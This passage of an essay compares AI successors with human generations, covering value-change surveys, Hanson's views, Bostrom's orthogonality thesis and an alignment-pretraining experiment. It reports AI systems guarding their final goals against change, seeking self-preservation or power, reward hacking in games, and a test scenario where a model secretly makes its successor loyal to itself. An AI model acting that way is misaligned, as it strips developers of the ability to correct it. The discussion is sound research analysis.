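Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compare Hong Kong with Canada. Income per head doubled in both places, from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong but fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada. The same amount of growth can therefore come with different amounts of value change, and even with change in opposite directions. Two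 places are too few to settle how growth affects values, though, and Hong Kong's passage from British to Chinese rule in 1997 may also have affected its people's values.

Hanson's own account of history weakens the link further. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says that farming pushed people away from the values of foragers and towards hierarchy and obedience, and that people have drifted part of the way back as wealth has relieved the pressure. They now keep farmers' values at work and foragers' values at home, where they prefer democracy, travel, art and more sexual freedom. If he is right, changes in values can partly cancel out even as growth accumulates, since the economy grew enormously over the last few centuries while people's values became in some respects more like those of their distant ancestors.

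Mowshowitz told Hanson that people are barely coping with the present rate of change. Hanson thought the economy could double every year and "we" would still adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy were. Those actors have always been human. If they were AI systems, the economy could adapt to very fast change even though the humans in it could not.

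### What surveys show about speed

Public opinion can change because individuals change their minds or because people with old views die and young people with new views take their place, which sociologists call cohort replacement. How fast values can change depends heavily on which process is at work. People can in principle change their minds overnight, but replacing the adults in a population takes decades.

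Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to tell the two apart. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which between 2006 and 2014 put the same questions to the same people three times over four years. Suppose someone gives one answer in the first interview and a different one in the second. If they really changed their mind, the second answer should be the better guide to what they say in the third. If they have a settled view and merely wobbled, or misunderstood the question, then the first two answers should be equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey put this into an equation:

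expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The important number is φ, which equals 0.5 if people's answers only fluctuate around settled views and rises towards 1 as more of the changes last.

φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the 183 questions and scales they tested. For 75 of the 183, about 40 percent, they found no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 gave a different answer in the second. If all 257 had only fluctuated between answers, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of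 lasting change. This share was below 1 percent for most questions and did not exceed 5 percent for any.

Younger adults changed more on some questions. For example, their views on whether most people can be trusted showed no sign of lasting change after age 30. Many other views, including most of those about race, gender and family, already seemed settled by 18, the youngest age in the survey. Hanson's generations therefore reflect a real pattern. People seem to form much of their outlook while young and keep it, so a society's values change largely because younger people replace older ones.

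Kiley and Vaisey's method can't distinguish errors in answering from wobbling, so they may have missed some real changes of mind. A shift that moved everyone the same way would also not show up in φ, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. And four years is a short time. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six much longer panel studies and found strong evidence that people change persistently over their lives. But these lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, so his results weaken the claim that adults are settled but don't overturn it.

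Even so, polls that repeat a question for decades show how far a population's views can change within a lifetime. Only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, when the polling company Gallup first asked about it. The Hill's *Americans approval of interracial marriage hits all time high of 94 percent* puts approval at 20 percent after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide in 1967. Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* describes a roughly linear rise to 87 percent by 2013, and its *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* reports 94 percent in 2021.

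Support for same-sex marriage changed faster. It rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, then fell to 65 percent by May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The latest poll included 1,001 adults, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). Its sampling error is about three points either way, so the reversal is probably real, especially as acceptance of gay and lesbian relations also fell.

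We can estimate how much of this change cohort replacement could explain. If adults live for about 60 years after turning 18 and the population stays the same size, about one adult in 60 is new each year. Opinion could then shift by at most 1.7 percentage points a year, even if everyone who died had held the old view and everyone who came of age held the new one. Nearly all American adults were replaced in the 63 years between the first and latest polls on interracial marriage, so replacement could account for the entire change. Gallup named it in 2011 as one factor in the rise. But in the 26 years from 1996 to 2022, replacement could have raised support for same-sex marriage by at most 43 points, and support rose by 44. Since young adults were never unanimous, many Americans must have changed their minds.

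Kiley and Vaisey reached the same conclusion using a different method. They found signs of lasting change in individuals' answers to all six questions about gay rights, while President Obama and other prominent politicians were endorsing same-sex marriage. Views on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but seem to have changed mainly through cohort replacement. So adults can revise even strongly held moral views within a few years when an issue is prominent and leaders they trust have changed their positions. This supports Hanson, since it means that values can change rapidly without AI, though such rapid change among adults seems to be the exception.

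### Similar families, diverging countries

Parents may slow this change by passing on their own views. A meta-analysis of prejudice and other attitudes towards social groups, *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?* (2013), pooled 131 studies of more than 45,000 pairs of parents and children. It found a medium-sized correlation between parents' and children's attitudes throughout childhood and adolescence. Its size depended partly on method, including whether parents reported their own attitudes or their children reported them.

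This is evidence that families matter, but it is weaker evidence about generational change than it seems. Parents and children share genes, neighbourhoods and schools, so some of the similarity may not come from what parents teach. A correlation also shows only whether more prejudiced parents tend to have more prejudiced children. If every child in a country were more tolerant than its parents by the same large amount, the correlation would be perfect even though the two generations' views differed greatly.

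Values also don't move in one direction across the world. Jackson and Medvedev used World Values Survey data from 406,185 respondents in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of the 40 questions that appeared in every round, they measured how widely countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew over time on 27 of the 40. It grew by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent for euthanasia, and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience.

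In each country's earliest survey, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the most recent surveys, the figure had fallen to 18 percent in Australia and risen to 49 percent in Pakistan. Australians now differ more from Pakistanis on this question than from Australians of about a generation ago.

The average trend across all 40 questions was small, and it slowed in the later surveys even though most countries kept getting richer. Different questions might have given a different result. Still, the findings make it hard to describe change in "human values" as movement from a single starting point along a single path. In *World Value Drift*, a blog post on the study, Hanson called the findings mildly good news because the rest of the world isn't following the rich Western countries. But he doubted this would last, because he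 thinks elites everywhere are closer to the Western trend and other people tend to follow elites eventually.

For the comparison with AI, the surveys support Hanson in showing that large changes in moral opinion within one lifetime are already normal. But they also show that people mostly see these changes in others rather than in themselves, and that births and deaths largely set the pace, which counts against him.

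### Whether the ancient Greeks would approve

Whether a change in values is a loss depends on what earlier people would have thought of it on reflection, not on how far or fast values moved. If they would have welcomed modern values once they understood the reasons for them, the change is progress by their own standards. But if they would have been horrified however long they thought about it, then older generations have been losing what they cared about throughout human history, and AI would only continue this.

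Hanson leans towards the darker view. When Mowshowitz asked him which changes people of the past would reject even on reflection, he listed several, in Lantz's paraphrase:

- People no longer worship their ancestors' gods or honour their family lines.
- They don't treat their elders with respect, and they talk back to authority.
- They indulge themselves more and are more promiscuous.
- They care more about romance and less about devotion to family.
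- They command and destroy nature on a scale that would disturb many ancient people.

Mowshowitz replied that societies once needed most of the old values on this list to stay prosperous and orderly. He views ancient worship as a practical transaction, and he similarly thinks people would give up these values once they learned that the need had passed. He thinks an average Greek or Egyptian would be shocked at first but would then see a lot of good in a world with less disease, longer lives and better houses. Hanson tried to set those benefits aside because they come from greater power, not different values. He also denied that people hold their attitudes to marriage, war or death because they are useful. A man who honours his father doesn't think of it as a way of keeping order, and wouldn't stop if someone showed him that order no longer required it.

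Hanson's argument is stronger here, because a value can exist because it was once useful and still be a final value for the person who holds it. But his list treats people in the past as if they all held the same values. Whether the Greeks would reject modern values depends greatly on which Greeks are meant. A Greek patriarch might well be horrified that people talk back to authority, while his daughters and slaves might be delighted.

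It also depends on what counts as reflection. Aaronson mentioned a Rebecca Goldstein novel in which Plato turns up in the present and absorbs modern attitudes almost at once. Aaronson found the speed implausible, but thought that after a decade modern life might seem ordinary to Plato. That may be true, but people can get used to almost anything, including things they would have been right to resist. If ten years of exposure were enough to count as endorsement, people would endorse nearly any future. Hanson pointed out that Plato might come round to modern opinions only because he is human, in which case his change of mind would be little evidence about whether humans and AI systems would ever come to agree.

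Carlsmith's more careful version of the test is whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad, after reflection, that they hadn't managed to make later people more like them. People today are glad that the Greeks didn't force them to stay Greek, but that doesn't show that successors should be left to choose their own values, because almost any creature is glad to have the values it has. If present humans accidentally created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered.

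Carlsmith's example is Aristotle, who thought that some people were slaves by nature. On an optimistic view, someone could explain to Aristotle why he was wrong, and he would come to agree. If he had prevented later generations from abolishing slavery, he would then have been making a mistake by his own standards. But Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature. He had heard the conclusion, if not the best arguments for it, and he rejected it. An optimist has to assume that Aristotle would have changed his mind if he had heard better arguments or hadn't depended on slaves.

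Hanson thinks argument and reflection explain little of how values have changed, and Carlsmith points out that this makes Hanson's position uncomfortable. If the Greeks would be horrified by the present even after full reflection, then people today who let values drift as the Greeks did should expect that they too would be horrified by the future, and it would be odd for them to find the comparison comforting.

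We can't test whether dead generations would come to approve of later values, but people who live through a change provide some evidence. Many Americans who opposed same-sex marriage in 1996 favoured it by 2022. By then they had lived with the change, met people it affected, and heard the arguments on both sides. Some may have thought it through, while others probably followed their party or their friends, and polls can't separate the two groups. Support has also declined since 2022, so people's approval at one moment may not be their final view.

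Mowshowitz tried the test in the other direction. He said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though not overjoyed. He thought the same was true of most past societies, and attributed this to particular features of biological humans. If people find most very distant human values tolerable, then human values may have changed less so far than Hanson's list suggests. But this is one person's intuition about societies he knows from books, and a slave in one of them might have judged that society differently.

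### What slows human change, and what AI could remove

For most of history, values changed too slowly for anyone to notice. Hanson explains why in an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. As late as 1700, he says, most people lived in one of several hundred thousand small peasant cultures, where they mainly tried to do things as their grandparents had. A village that adopted harmful customs was likely to succumb to famine, disease or war, and its neighbours would absorb what was left. Nations and a shared world elite have since replaced most of that variety, and wealth and peace have made mistakes much easier to survive.

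Hanson now finds this alarming. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he argues that the present rate of change in fundamental values has almost no precedent, and that people shouldn't feel safe just because earlier changes turned out all right. This is in tension with his advice about AI. If past success is poor evidence that today's much faster drift in human values will go well, it must be even poorer evidence about AI successors, whose values might change faster still.

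The checks that remain among humans come from how people grow up, live alongside one another and die. AI could weaken each of these checks, though in some cases it could strengthen them.

Raising a child takes most of twenty years, which limits how soon a new generation can arrive and gives parents a long time to influence it. Developers can train a new AI system in months. They may also be able to pass on values much more exactly than parents can, through the copying and explicit encoding that Hanson foresaw. In his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Hanson says that faster change would cause conflict with or without AI, but concedes that complete control over a successor's values seems feasible only if the successor is an AI. If these methods work, AI could slow value change almost to nothing, but if they fail, developers will have much less time than parents do to notice and correct the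 mistake.

Overlap slows change because young people arrive a few at a time. About one adult in 60 is new each year, so newcomers spend decades in workplaces, families and governments that older people still largely run. They have to get along with their elders, who have time to persuade them and are sometimes persuaded by them. By contrast, a company can deploy millions of copies of a new AI system on the same day and replace them all with a different system a few months later. Aaronson expects superintelligence to arrive less abruptly than this suggests, because people would already be working closely with many weaker AI systems by then. That would give people some practice, but not decades with any one generation of AI systems, and what they learned from one generation might not apply to the next.

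Most adults keep the views they formed when young, so a new outlook often becomes the majority view only as older people die, which limits how fast it can spread. AI systems don't age, so nothing forces a system with old values to be replaced. If AI also helped people live much longer, the same older humans would go on voting and owning property, and cohort replacement would slow down for humans too. But developers can retire an entire generation of AI systems in an afternoon. AI could therefore keep one set of values in place far longer than any human society has, or replace it faster.

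Faster change alone would make AI successors different from human generations only in degree, since human generations already range from farmers who saw almost no change to Americans who saw opinion on interracial marriage reverse. But human generations have kept the peace partly because newcomers arrived gradually and stayed long enough for old and young to adjust to each other. AI successors that arrived all at once and were gone within a year would not allow that adjustment, which would make them different in kind. Developers and governments can avoid this because they decide how quickly one AI generation replaces another, whereas biology sets the pace for humans.

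## Whether an intelligent system could have any goals at all

A slow handover to AI successors would still alarm people if the successors wanted something no human generation has wanted. Human generations disagree about obedience, marriage and religion. Many people who fear AI think an artificial mind might care about none of these and want only as many paperclips as possible, yet be extremely good at getting them.

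The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

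His main argument is that working out how to get something is the same kind of task whatever the thing is. A program that finds the fastest route across a city works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car, and improving it doesn't change where the driver wants to go.

Bostrom also thinks people underestimate how different minds could be, because they judge by the differences between humans, whose brains are all nearly alike. Even an intelligent alien might care about food, injury or its young because it evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. He finds it easy to conceive of one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

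An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is truly worth doing and then want to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire would answer this objection. Bostrom draws support from Hume but doesn't rely on him. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a system might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire.

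Under Bostrom's definition, an intelligent agent can also have foolish preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and it is this skill that helps predict what he will bring about.

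### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate anyone, but it turns all the matter it can reach, including humans, into paperclips.

The example gives one conceivable exception, which is enough to refute some people's view that a superintelligent system must have sensible or decent goals. It isn't a forecast that anyone will build such a system. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

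He adds that simple goals of this kind would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. The orthogonality thesis does not support this prediction about engineering, which is also less plausible for systems that learn from human writing.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The thesis can't by itself show that AI systems differ from children, because it applies to possible children too. A human brain wired to care about nothing but paperclips is just as conceivable as a computer with that goal. Parents don't worry about having such a child, because the processes that form children's values make it extremely unlikely. Similarly, a printer could bind any sequence of letters as a book, but a customer who knows this still knows almost nothing about what a bookshop stocks, because writers and publishers choose the sequences.

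The comparison with children therefore turns on which goals are likely, and the argument for a difference needs a second premise about how goals are selected:

- An intelligent system could have almost any final goal.
- The processes that select the goals of AI systems are likely to produce goals far outside the range that human generations have had.
- So AI successors, unlike children, are likely to have goals far outside that range.

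People who fear AI sometimes defend the first premise at length and then write as if they had also established the second. The number of possible goals doesn't establish the second premise. If every conceivable goal were equally likely, goals that suited humans would almost never come up, but nobody picks an AI system's goals at random.

Bostrom himself lists ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goal they intended, or it might inherit human goals if engineers made it by copying a brain. Almost any final goal would also give it reasons to pursue certain other things as means, such as its own survival. This last prediction may be less secure, because some standard arguments for it may not work if people know nothing about the system's goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who put the chance of failing to align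 extremely powerful AI above a half, concede this point.

Designers might fail, of course. Even then, reason or competition might keep AI goals within bounds.

### Whether intelligence would improve a system's goals

The psychology paper *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become more moral as they become more capable. In his 2010 article, Chalmers sets out what would have to be true for this to happen. On a Humean view, values are independent of intelligence, so a superintelligent system could have terrible ones. On a Kantian view, moral requirements follow from reason itself and apply to any rational agent. If Kant was right, people would have less control over a superintelligent system's values, but those values would improve as the system became more rational.

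A Kantian could defend Hanson's comparison by arguing that humans and AI systems would share reason even if they shared no biology. Hanson can't easily use this defence himself, since he thinks reasoning explains little of how human values have changed.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence need not have good goals. The philosopher Peter Railton points out that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits, and suggests that a system may be unable to fully learn to respond to the facts without also learning to respond to what matters morally. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it, so a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips.

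This reply is less decisive if Railton means that learning to be moved by other people's interests is part of learning in general. But then he would need evidence from minds unlike ours. Humans rely on the same inherited drives to learn about the world and about one another, so the two kinds of learning might occur together in humans even if a machine could do one without the other.

Dung also answers an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström that combines two positions in moral philosophy. Moral realists think there are objective moral truths, which a superintelligence would presumably know if anyone could. Moral internalists think nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. If both views are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature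 of morality, about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent internalism. However, Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

He answers that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a professor could exist and deny only that his statements express genuine moral judgements. They could say the same about a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

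Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals set by something else. Someone raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon think a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. A system with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but they doubt that it would be so dangerous. Programs that play the board game Go better than any human, for example, have no information about the world beyond the board.

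Their objection is a useful warning against switching between the two meanings, but instrumental intelligence doesn't have to be as narrow as a Go program's. A system that planned, persuaded and invented better than people could escape their control even if it never questioned its goals. The ability to question a goal also doesn't give a system a motive to drop it. A system that wanted only paperclips would have a motive to keep that goal, because it would expect fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

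People revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon stress. Dung suggests that they don't revise their most basic ones, such as the drive to eat, though some hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. A better explanation may be that humans have many final values, which often conflict, so they can use some to criticise others. A slaveholder who also cared about fairness had a value that an argument against slavery could appeal to. An AI system with a single final goal would have no other final value with which to criticise it. One with many conflicting goals might reflect on them much as people do, but its conclusions would depend on which goals it started with.

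In the 2012 symposium, the physicist Frank Tipler calls a good outcome inevitable. He argues from physics that superintelligence must arrive. In Chalmers's summary of the argument, the universe has to end in collapse, the collapse can obey the laws of physics only if intelligent beings steer it, and no carbon-based life could survive long enough to do so. Chalmers expects most physicists to question key steps, and notes that a system no more intelligent than a human might be able to steer the collapse. Even if the physics were right, it would show only that some very durable intelligence will exist. Concluding that the outcome will be good also requires a link between intelligence and values, such as the one Kantians propose.

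In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan asks what a mind without our biological heritage might be like. He thinks the kindly AI and the psychopathic AI of popular fiction are both human stereotypes. In his view, humans have a sense of being a separate self with a life to lose because evolution built them to protect themselves and their young. He imagines AI systems that regularly split and merge, pooling their memories, so that none of them has a long life story of its own. Such minds might lose interest in their own survival. They might also have no motive to reproduce or improve themselves, in which case the intelligence explosion would stop.

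Shanahan wisely says he isn't making predictions. Chalmers observes that these superintelligent beings seem to share Shanahan's sympathies for Buddhism and Wittgenstein, and jokes that by the same reasoning they will certainly be dualists.

Shanahan also suggests that only systems organised in certain ways may be capable of open-ended creativity. If so, highly intelligent minds might be less varied than Bostrom supposes. But this wouldn't necessarily rule out dangerous ones. Shanahan accepts that people could still build powerful, destructive systems that never reached the detached state he describes.

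### What competition selects for

Hanson objects that competition would not favour a paperclip maximizer. A system that turned its resources into useless paperclips would have fewer left for growth than its rivals and would fall behind.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on an online forum, develops a similar argument. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it argues that we shouldn't expect such a goal to last in a system that keeps redesigning itself among competitors. The system would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and it would have to resist changes to its motives that would make it more effective. A system that valued greater intelligence for its own sake would avoid both problems.

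The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer could behave just as a more competitive system would, and start making paperclips only after it had won. The essay argues that motives adopted this way may not survive repeated redesign. That is possible, but the essay doesn't measure the disadvantages it describes, and remembering its goal of making paperclips seems a small burden for a system that could take over the world.

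Even if Hanson's objection succeeds, it offers little comfort, because competition selects for survival and growth, not for what humans care about. Suppose two AI systems start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year. The other spends part of its income on the welfare of retired humans and grows by 9 percent. The second system has about 29 percent of their combined wealth after a century and about 1 percent after five centuries, just as it would if it had spent the same money on paperclips.

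Waiting also suits some goals better than others. A system that wanted to make paperclips could put it off for five centuries, but one that cared about people alive now would have to devote resources to their welfare in the meantime.

Competition doesn't always produce ruthlessness. Human kindness evolved under competition, among ancestors who kept needing one another's help. An AI system that people like also has an advantage as long as people are the customers, but that advantage would shrink if AI systems came to do most of their business with one another.

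Competition may not favour intelligence. A commenter on the forum essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly, using few resources, might outcompete a few very clever ones.

Competition between developers could make some goals more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an AI system's desire for self-preservation or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe in a future where people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models. Developers could bring about this future without any hostility toward AI systems, since they may retire old models only to keep up with rivals.

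### Whether a system could fix its values

Competition can keep reshaping goals only if goals keep changing. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve those goals if it still has them later. A software agent might be able to prevent such changes by copying itself exactly, which human parents cannot do.

If AI systems could do this reliably, their first goals would matter enormously, however those goals arose. A goal produced by an accident of training could last indefinitely, and so could a concern for humans. If they couldn't, competition would keep selecting among whatever goals appeared. There would then be less reason to worry about a paperclip maximizer and more reason to worry about the gradual loss of everything humans value.

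However, a system that checks whether each successor shares its goals will adopt new designs more slowly than one that accepts any powerful successor. Among evenly matched rivals, competition may therefore favour systems that care less about preserving their values.

A system with no rivals could survive even if it were much slower. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its own argument. It replies that such a system would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it hadn't foreseen. Those tasks require great intelligence, but it is hard to see why they would require a new final goal.

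Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent would have reason to change its own final goals. For example, if others didn't trust it to keep its bargains, it might make promise-keeping a final goal and let them verify the change. This would be very useful for Hanson's contracts between generations, which depend on the stronger party keeping its word. But an AI system would have this reason to reassure humans only while it wanted something from them.

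### A fanatic, an emulation and an AI designed from scratch

Some highly intelligent people devote their lives to one cause. They show that great intelligence can go with a narrow goal even in humans, so a narrow goal alone wouldn't make an AI system different in kind. But these people also get hungry and lonely, need followers, and may have attachments that could draw them away from the cause. They die after some decades, and their children may reject it. Human biology allows this single-mindedness but makes it hard to sustain and even harder to pass on.

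Suppose engineers then made a working copy of his brain on a computer. The emulation could keep his values, as Chalmers expects, though Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancements might corrupt them. An emulation of an ordinary parent would start out much closer to a human child than a newly designed AI system would. But the emulated fanatic wouldn't age, and he could copy himself to produce a million equally devoted followers. Competition could also change a population of ordinary emulations. If employers kept copying the hardest workers, the population might soon have values that are very rare among humans, even though every member began as a copy of a human.

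An AI system designed from scratch has no human original to inherit values from. Dung gives some reason to think that developers could train it towards almost anything. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward, and developers can choose almost any rule for awarding it, so long as the rewards aren't too rare. Some programs that play video games have become very good at collecting rewards by moving in circles indefinitely, which their designers didn't intend and which achieves nothing worthwhile.

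Dung suggests that the reward rule determines the system's final goal. This is doubtful, because a system might come to want something that merely accompanied the reward in training. Evolution rewarded human ancestors for leaving descendants, but many people want sweet food and use birth control. Dung also leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to do a wide range of complicated real-world tasks well. If such ability depended on having certain goals, or if developers could reach it only by training systems on human writing, the goals of capable AI systems would vary much less than the orthogonality thesis allows.

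## What AI systems inherit from the people who make them

Today's most capable AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to be useful. If they pick up human values from this writing, it matters much less that an artificial mind could in principle have almost any goal. Hanson thinks they do pick up human values, and he counts such systems as family.

### Hanson's case that AIs are descendants

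In 2012 Hanson openly stretched the word "descendant" to cover machines. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay for Quillette from 2023, he calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". His argument goes like this:

- A person's "genes" are whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants.
- For at least the last ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture, not in DNA.
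- People want AI systems to share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, markets, law and liberty.
- AI systems that help to build better ones will tend to pass these tendencies on.
- So AI systems carry human "genes", which makes them human descendants.

Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, even very strange descendants, and that anyone with an instinct to fight AI is therefore making an evolutionary mistake.

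Hanson compares AI systems with people who leave Earth. He thinks it would be a mistake to ban space settlement for fear that the settlers, with so much more room, would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. He argues that no settlers exist yet, and that people have no evolved reason to prefer descendants who stay to descendants who go. In his view, AI systems are also descendants, and they will spread out among the possible kinds of mind as settlers would spread out in space. He allows that some people might reasonably object if they expected their own descendants to be badly suited to space.

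That exception is larger than he suggests, since nobody's biological descendants are suited to life as software. Settlers would also take human bodies and brains with them, so people on Earth could predict much of what they would care about. The comparison works for AI only if culture can pass on what matters without the biology, and Hanson's critics doubt that it can.

The phrase "mind children" comes from the title of a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*, he imagines robots that could carry on human culture and improve themselves without help from people, leaving human DNA "out of a job". Moravec called this a genetic takeover, a phrase he reused in the subtitle of *Human Culture* (1989). The idea still has admirers. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with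 a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

Moravec acknowledged more frankly than Hanson that something loses when AI systems succeed humans. Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, argues in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that Hanson has confused genes with memes, pieces of culture that spread from person to person. Humans inherit in several ways, each with its own line of descent, and AI systems would probably inherit human memes but not human DNA. If they replaced biological people, the cultural line would continue while the genetic line ended, so an instinct to resist them need not be an evolutionary mistake. Tyler also objects that Hanson's definition of descendants is loose enough to include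 the gut bacteria that people excrete.

Tyler is right about natural selection, but many people don't care much about their DNA. Adoptive parents pass on a language, a sense of humour and perhaps a religion to a child who has none of their particular genes, and people still regard the child as theirs. This seems to help Hanson, because it shows that parents can do without their own genes. But an adopted child still has human genes, so adoption doesn't show that culture would have the same effect on something with none.

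The critic who compared AI systems to a computer virus, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, adds that developers can choose how much the systems they build resemble descendants. Someone who wants people to treat AI systems as descendants therefore has to show that the systems will be like descendants in the ways that matter, or that developers ought to make them that way. A virus carries some human culture, including a programming language and a good deal of knowledge about security, but it doesn't value any of it. Hanson writes that people are giving AI systems tendencies to "express and value" human things, as if doing one meant doing the other, but a library expresses nearly everything humans have cared about without valuing any of it.

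### Learning values from text

Human values could pass to an AI system in at least three ways. A model could learn them from human writing, developers could shape them with feedback, and customers could favour products that behave like people. In his essay, Hanson says little about how well any of these works.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in billions of texts, a stage called pretraining. A model that can predict how a widow's letter continues, or how a jury will react to a confession, must have learned a lot about what matters to people. Heylighen thinks models absorb values together with knowledge, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

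A model can learn from its training text what people value without coming to value it. The text also includes swindles, threats and propaganda, and the model has to predict those just as well. Children hear about cruelty too, but they spend years with a few people who mostly want them to be kind, and each child grows up to be one person. A pretrained model is more like a very good mimic, which can continue a text as a saint or a fraudster depending on how the text begins.

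Such a model learns, among other things, how people expect an AI to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the model's own behavior. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text to filter out most writing about AI. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One version's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

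The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. In one situation, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like 2,671 of these, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

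| Writing about AI in the training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Most of it removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9 percent | 6 percent |

The result for good AI is impressive, especially on the held-back questions, which had no matching documents. The result for bad AI is much weaker, and it disappeared on those questions. Each question had two options, so a model answering at random would choose the misaligned one half the time. The models that learned from ordinary text were not far from that rate, so calling them misaligned would be an overstatement.

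Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training as helpful assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had learned from stories about good AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model that had learned from ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had learned from stories about bad AI also did better than the one that had learned from ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

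The study has limits. The models were small and far behind the best ones, the team could not afford to repeat each training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The good model may only have learned that AI assistants in stories pick the nicer option. Still, the experiment gives Hanson some support, because it shows that the culture a model learns from can affect how it behaves even after its makers have tried to train it. This kind of inheritance is also unlike a child's, because children don't usually learn how to behave from millions of stories that predict what they will do.

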